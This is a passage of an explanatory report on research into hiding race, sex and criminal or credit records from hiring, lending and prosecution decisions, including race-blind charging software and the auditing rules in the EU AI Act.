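To see whether employers did this, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect in 2015. The applicants were all young men seeking entry-level jobs, mostly in shops and restaurants. Each store received a pair of applications, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. The researchers randomly assigned felony convictions to some applicants. Employers that asked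 about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with one and 13.4% of those without.

The table shows callback rates at the employers that had to remove the question, based on J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

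Something else might have widened the gap during the same months. Agan and Starr therefore used employers whose forms had never asked about convictions as a comparison:

- effect of the law = change in the gap at employers that removed the question − change in the gap at employers that never asked it

By this calculation, the laws widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. White applicants with convictions gained many callbacks, while Black applicants without convictions lost some. Employers could no longer see on the form that these Black applicants had a clean record, and their names led employers to suspect that they didn't.

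The employers also guessed badly about who had a criminal record. Some of the invented applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, giving employers accurate figures might have narrowed the gap, though the experiment did not test this.

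Invented applicants can't go to interviews, so the experiment measured callbacks rather than jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied employment using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, from 2004 to 2014. They compared places that adopted a ban-the-box law with places that had not. After a law took effect, Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. An earlier version, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* (2016), also reports a fall of 2.3 points for Hispanic men, with weaker statistical support.

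Later work has cast doubt on the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in Doleac and Hansen's coding of the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the estimate from the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, was no longer statistically significant.

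Kaestner and Wang extended the period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a degree by 3 to 4 points between 2004 and 2014, raised it by about 2 points between 2014 and 2019, and had no significant effect over the whole period. The early reduction came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. They consider an effect that large implausible, and it is hard to see how changing state agencies' forms could affect employment so much.

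These results are compatible with the callback experiment, because a man whom one restaurant chain passes over may find work at another, and some employers ignore the law. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in which 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still asked about criminal records in 2016. The experiment is good evidence of how employers reacted when the question disappeared from their forms, but there is no solid evidence that the laws reduced Black men's employment overall, and little sign in the national data that they raised it.

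Advocates and researchers disagree about what to do next. NELP's *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a critique by a workers' advocacy group, rejects the conclusion that the policy does more harm than good. J-PAL suggests that employers could hide names as well as records, which would remove the clue they seem to have used, but Agan and Starr did not test this.

### Credit reports

Eleven US states restrict employers' access to applicants' credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025) found in *Deleting a Signal* that these bans lowered Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Black workers who were hired were 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which suggests that employers were making worse matches.

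Bartik and Nelson's explanation concerns the evidence that remained. Without credit reports, employers relied more on tools such as interviews, and the random error in these tools had a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones. In the earlier formula for statistical discrimination, the weight on individual evidence is

- *λ* = variation in ability / (variation in ability + variation in error)

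where variation means variance, the square of the standard deviation. An error with a 60% higher standard deviation has 2.56 times the variance. Suppose ability varies equally in both groups and *λ* is 0.5 for a white applicant's interview. It is then about 0.28 for a Black applicant's. If each of them performs 10 points above the average for their group, the employer raises its estimate of the white applicant by 5 points and of the Black applicant by only 2.8. A credit report may be a poor guide to job performance and still help the second applicant, because the alternative is worse.

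The bans did help the people whose reports looked bad. Friedberg and Hynes studied unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting expenses, and found that the bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%. This is compatible with Bartik and Nelson's result, since most Black job-seekers may not have had such trouble. Employers may also have responded by hiring less. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortes, Glover and Tasci, 2022) estimates that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered.

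An employer that redacts applications for an AI screener faces the same choice about each fact. If it removes employment dates to protect people with gaps in their work history but leaves the names, a model might use the names to guess the missing information, as employers in New Jersey seem to have done.

### Lending without knowing an applicant's sex

In US consumer lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to base decisions on race or sex, and Regulation B generally bars them from asking about either. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that lenders' models therefore exclude both but can still inadvertently favor some groups.

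Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public dataset from a global online lender to simulate three kinds of law:

1. The lender may collect applicants' gender and use it in the model that decides on loans.
2. The lender may collect gender but may not use it in that model.
3. The lender may not collect gender at all.

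They found that forbidding the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits.

This follows if women repay more reliably than men whose files look the same. Suppose that among applicants with a certain income and credit history, 6% of the women and 10% of the men would default, and the lender accepts anyone with a risk below 7%. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a model without gender data estimates everyone's risk at 8%, so the lender rejects them all. The lender would accept the women if the model used gender.

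Which model is fairer depends on the measure. In a paired test, where only the applicant's gender changes, the blind model makes the same decision both times, while the model that uses gender rejects a man it would have accepted if he were a woman. US law treats that as disparate treatment. Kelley and colleagues asked whether equally reliable borrowers had equal chances of approval, and by that standard the blind model treats women worse.

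In simple statistical models, the harm came from omitted-variable bias, as in the earlier postcode example. In more complex machine learning models, it came from changes in how developers built and trained the model without gender, including which other inputs they chose. The complex models discriminated less than the simple ones. Some remedies, such as rebalancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, worked without using gender as an input. But a lender can't rebalance its data this way unless it knows or estimates the gender of past borrowers.

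The study is a simulation using one lender's data. In a market where women repay less reliably than men with similar files, the same ban would instead favor women.

A dispute over the Apple Card showed how hard it can be for a lender that doesn't record gender to answer a complaint of gender bias. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it didn't know applicants' gender when it made credit decisions. Many people found this unconvincing, because a model can discriminate through other information.

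New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women. Differences in credit scores, debts, income and missed payments explained the decisions that customers had complained about. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit history. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

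The finding means the bank applied its criteria consistently, but those criteria could still be unfair to a wife who has little credit history of her own because she has spent years as an authorized user of her husband's card.

### Why mortgage lenders have to ask

Mortgage lending follows almost the opposite rule. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and report the answers and the outcome of each application to the government. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record its own judgment based on their appearance and surname. The lender still may not use any of this information in its decision.

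Journalists, researchers and regulators can compare approval rates by race for any large mortgage lender, but nobody can do the same for a credit card company from public records. A gap in the mortgage data doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because the public version omits credit scores and the gap may reflect differences in creditworthiness. But regulators can use such gaps to decide which lenders to investigate, and can then demand the full files.

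This arrangement relies on an instruction to ignore the answers. A lender can make compliance easier by keeping them out of the file its underwriters or model receive.

### Redacting police reports

Criminal justice institutions have begun to redact free text on a large scale. After police arrest someone in the United States, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, often based mainly on a written police report. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe software they built at Stanford University to remove signs of race from these reports, which they tried in a large district attorney's office.

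The software masks stated race, hair and eye color, places and people's names. This includes the names of police officers, since a prosecutor may remember which neighborhood an officer works in. It replaces each item with a label, such as "Victim 1", so that the reader can still follow who did what. It has to distinguish "black" as a person's race from "black" as the color of a jacket. In a check of 30 reports, it masked 97% of what a human redactor had removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

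The prosecutor works in two stages:

1. She reads the redacted report and records whether she would probably charge the suspect.
2. A day or two later, she reads the full report, looks at any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. If it differs from her earlier one, she has to explain why in writing.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested for leakage by measuring how well a reader could tell which cases involved a Black suspect. They used AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

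| Reader | What the reader saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The alleged crime only | 0.63 |
| Researcher | Redacted reports, one at a time | 0.65 |
| Researcher | Redacted reports, in pairs | 0.70 |
| Software | Redacted report and basic case details | 0.75 |
| Software | Everything except the suspect's stated race | 0.92 |

The first row is a practical limit on what redaction can hide, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. The researcher did only slightly better than that, so redaction hid most of what the full report revealed. But the software detected cues in the redacted text that the researcher missed. It used a simple method, averaging the meanings of the words in a report, so a current language model might recover more, as better classifiers did with résumés.

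Prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews. The next table compares the final decisions in those cases with decisions in cases that had no blind review.

| Suspects | Charged after a blind review | Charged without one |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

Despite the seemingly large rise for Hispanic suspects, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, either overall or for any racial group compared with white suspects, after adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other differences. They made these adjustments because the cases were not fully randomized. Supervisors could reassign cases, and prosecutors could skip the blind review. The researchers had expected little change because their analysis of the office's previous six years of decisions had found no significant racial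 difference in charging and, as in the hiring trials, redaction can only remove a bias that exists.

The pilot was also far too small to detect a modest bias. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) plan a larger trial. They calculate that about 49,000 cases would give an 81% chance of detecting redaction's effect if Black and Hispanic suspects were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher and redaction removed nine tenths of that gap. The registry entry, last updated in December 2024, lists no results.

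Prosecutors changed their decision at the second stage in 35% of the 416 cases with both decisions. In 95 cases they went from a likely charge to dismissal, and in 49 they went the other way. New evidence may explain most of these changes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors may be harsher when a report has no names, because the suspect seems less like a person, or that they may lean toward charging when they are unsure. Redacting cases for language models might have similar side effects, which is a reason to compare overall decision rates as well as the gap between groups.

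### California's race-blind charging law

California made this procedure compulsory from January 1, 2025. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts must first decide whether to charge, then review the complete file. The office must record any change of decision and the reason for it. Prosecutors may exclude some kinds of cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and fights caught on video. Former legislator Kevin McCarty, who wrote the law, told the commission that these cases need evidence beyond the police report.

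Language models now do much of the redaction. In *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, Poggio (2025) reports that 34 of California's 58 counties use free software from the Computational Policy Lab, the group that ran the original pilot and is now at Harvard. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models removes the racial information in a minute or two. The model has to read that information to remove it, but the prosecutor who makes the decision sees only the redacted text. Self-blinding aims for the same separation, but with a second copy of the model making the decision instead of a person.

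The second review costs more than the software. Prosecutors using the lab's system told the lab that blind charging added about 20% to the time they spent on a case. Santa Clara County estimated its costs at $2.0 million for the 2024–25 financial year and $4.3 million for the next, while Sutter County, which has far fewer people, estimated $39,160 and $21,120. San Francisco, where the pilot began in 2019, was not complying in early 2025 because it lacked the money, according to GovTech's *Shifting to 'Race-Blind' Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys' Technology*. The law sets no penalty for noncompliance. On August 14, 2026, the commission ruled that the state must reimburse cities and counties for most of the new work.

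Yolo County, which adopted the system in 2021, found no statistically significant racial difference in its charging decisions. Jeff Reisig, its district attorney, told Poggio that the result was good news and that the system builds public trust. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, objected that the cases still come from heavily policed neighborhoods and that prosecutors eventually learn the suspect's race. Both can be right, because a prosecutor who treats every report alike will still pass on any disparity in policing.

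### Auditing a blind decision

An organization can't measure how its decisions differ by an attribute, such as race, if it has no data on that attribute. It can show that its model has no field for race, but it can't calculate an approval rate for Black applicants without knowing which applicants are Black. Kelley and colleagues argue that collecting gender would at least let lenders check their models for bias, according to the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*.

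Many US lenders and regulators estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that two groups are equally large, that the estimate is right for 80% of each, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. Then:

- measured gap = true gap × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = true gap × 0.6

A true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6. If the mistakes are more common among, say, Black applicants in mostly white neighborhoods, who may also be richer, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

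Paired tests do not need anyone's real data, because the tester chooses the names. They can show that a model reacts to a name, but not how a rule about work history or credit scores affects the women and men who actually apply. Measuring that effect requires data on those applicants' real outcomes and attributes.

The practical solution is to collect the attribute but keep it apart from the decision:

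1. The applicant answers demographic questions on a separate, optional form, which explains that the answers won't affect the outcome.
2. The organization stores the answers under a case number in a database that recruiters, underwriters and the decision model can't open.
3. After the decisions, an auditor matches the answers to the outcomes and reports only totals for each group.

California's law similarly hides race from the prosecutor at the first stage, but it requires counties to collect anonymized data on suspects' race, along with the cases where the decision changed or the redaction failed, and to make the data available for research. Regulation B also has an exception that lets a lender ask about race or sex to test its own compliance, if it tells applicants that answering is optional.

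Separate storage has weaknesses. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the audit can miss those it is meant to protect. Small employers may have too few applicants in a group for a meaningful comparison. The protection also depends on the organization keeping the databases apart, since a developer who links them for an audit could then use the linked data to train the next model.

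### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European data protection law treats race, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. This discouraged companies from collecting what they would need to find bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, a class that includes most AI for hiring, for credit scoring and for grading students. They may process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on several conditions:

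- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse, controls who has access and disguises people's identities.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can audit for bias on those grounds under the ordinary rules for personal data.

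In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that would extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring, credit and education now begin on December 2, 2027.

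### Disparate impact in the United States

US federal policy has moved away from judging decisions by their effects on different groups. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive its funding, and the change to Regulation B followed in 2026.

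Employers can still face lawsuits over unequal effects, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Civil Rights Act allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows that they can also bring such claims against companies that make screening software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His application named Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could suggest his race even if the application didn't state it.

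In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead. In May 2025, it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim, but did not decide whether the software disadvantages older people. Deciding that requires comparing the results for older and younger applicants, which is possible only with a reliable record of their ages.
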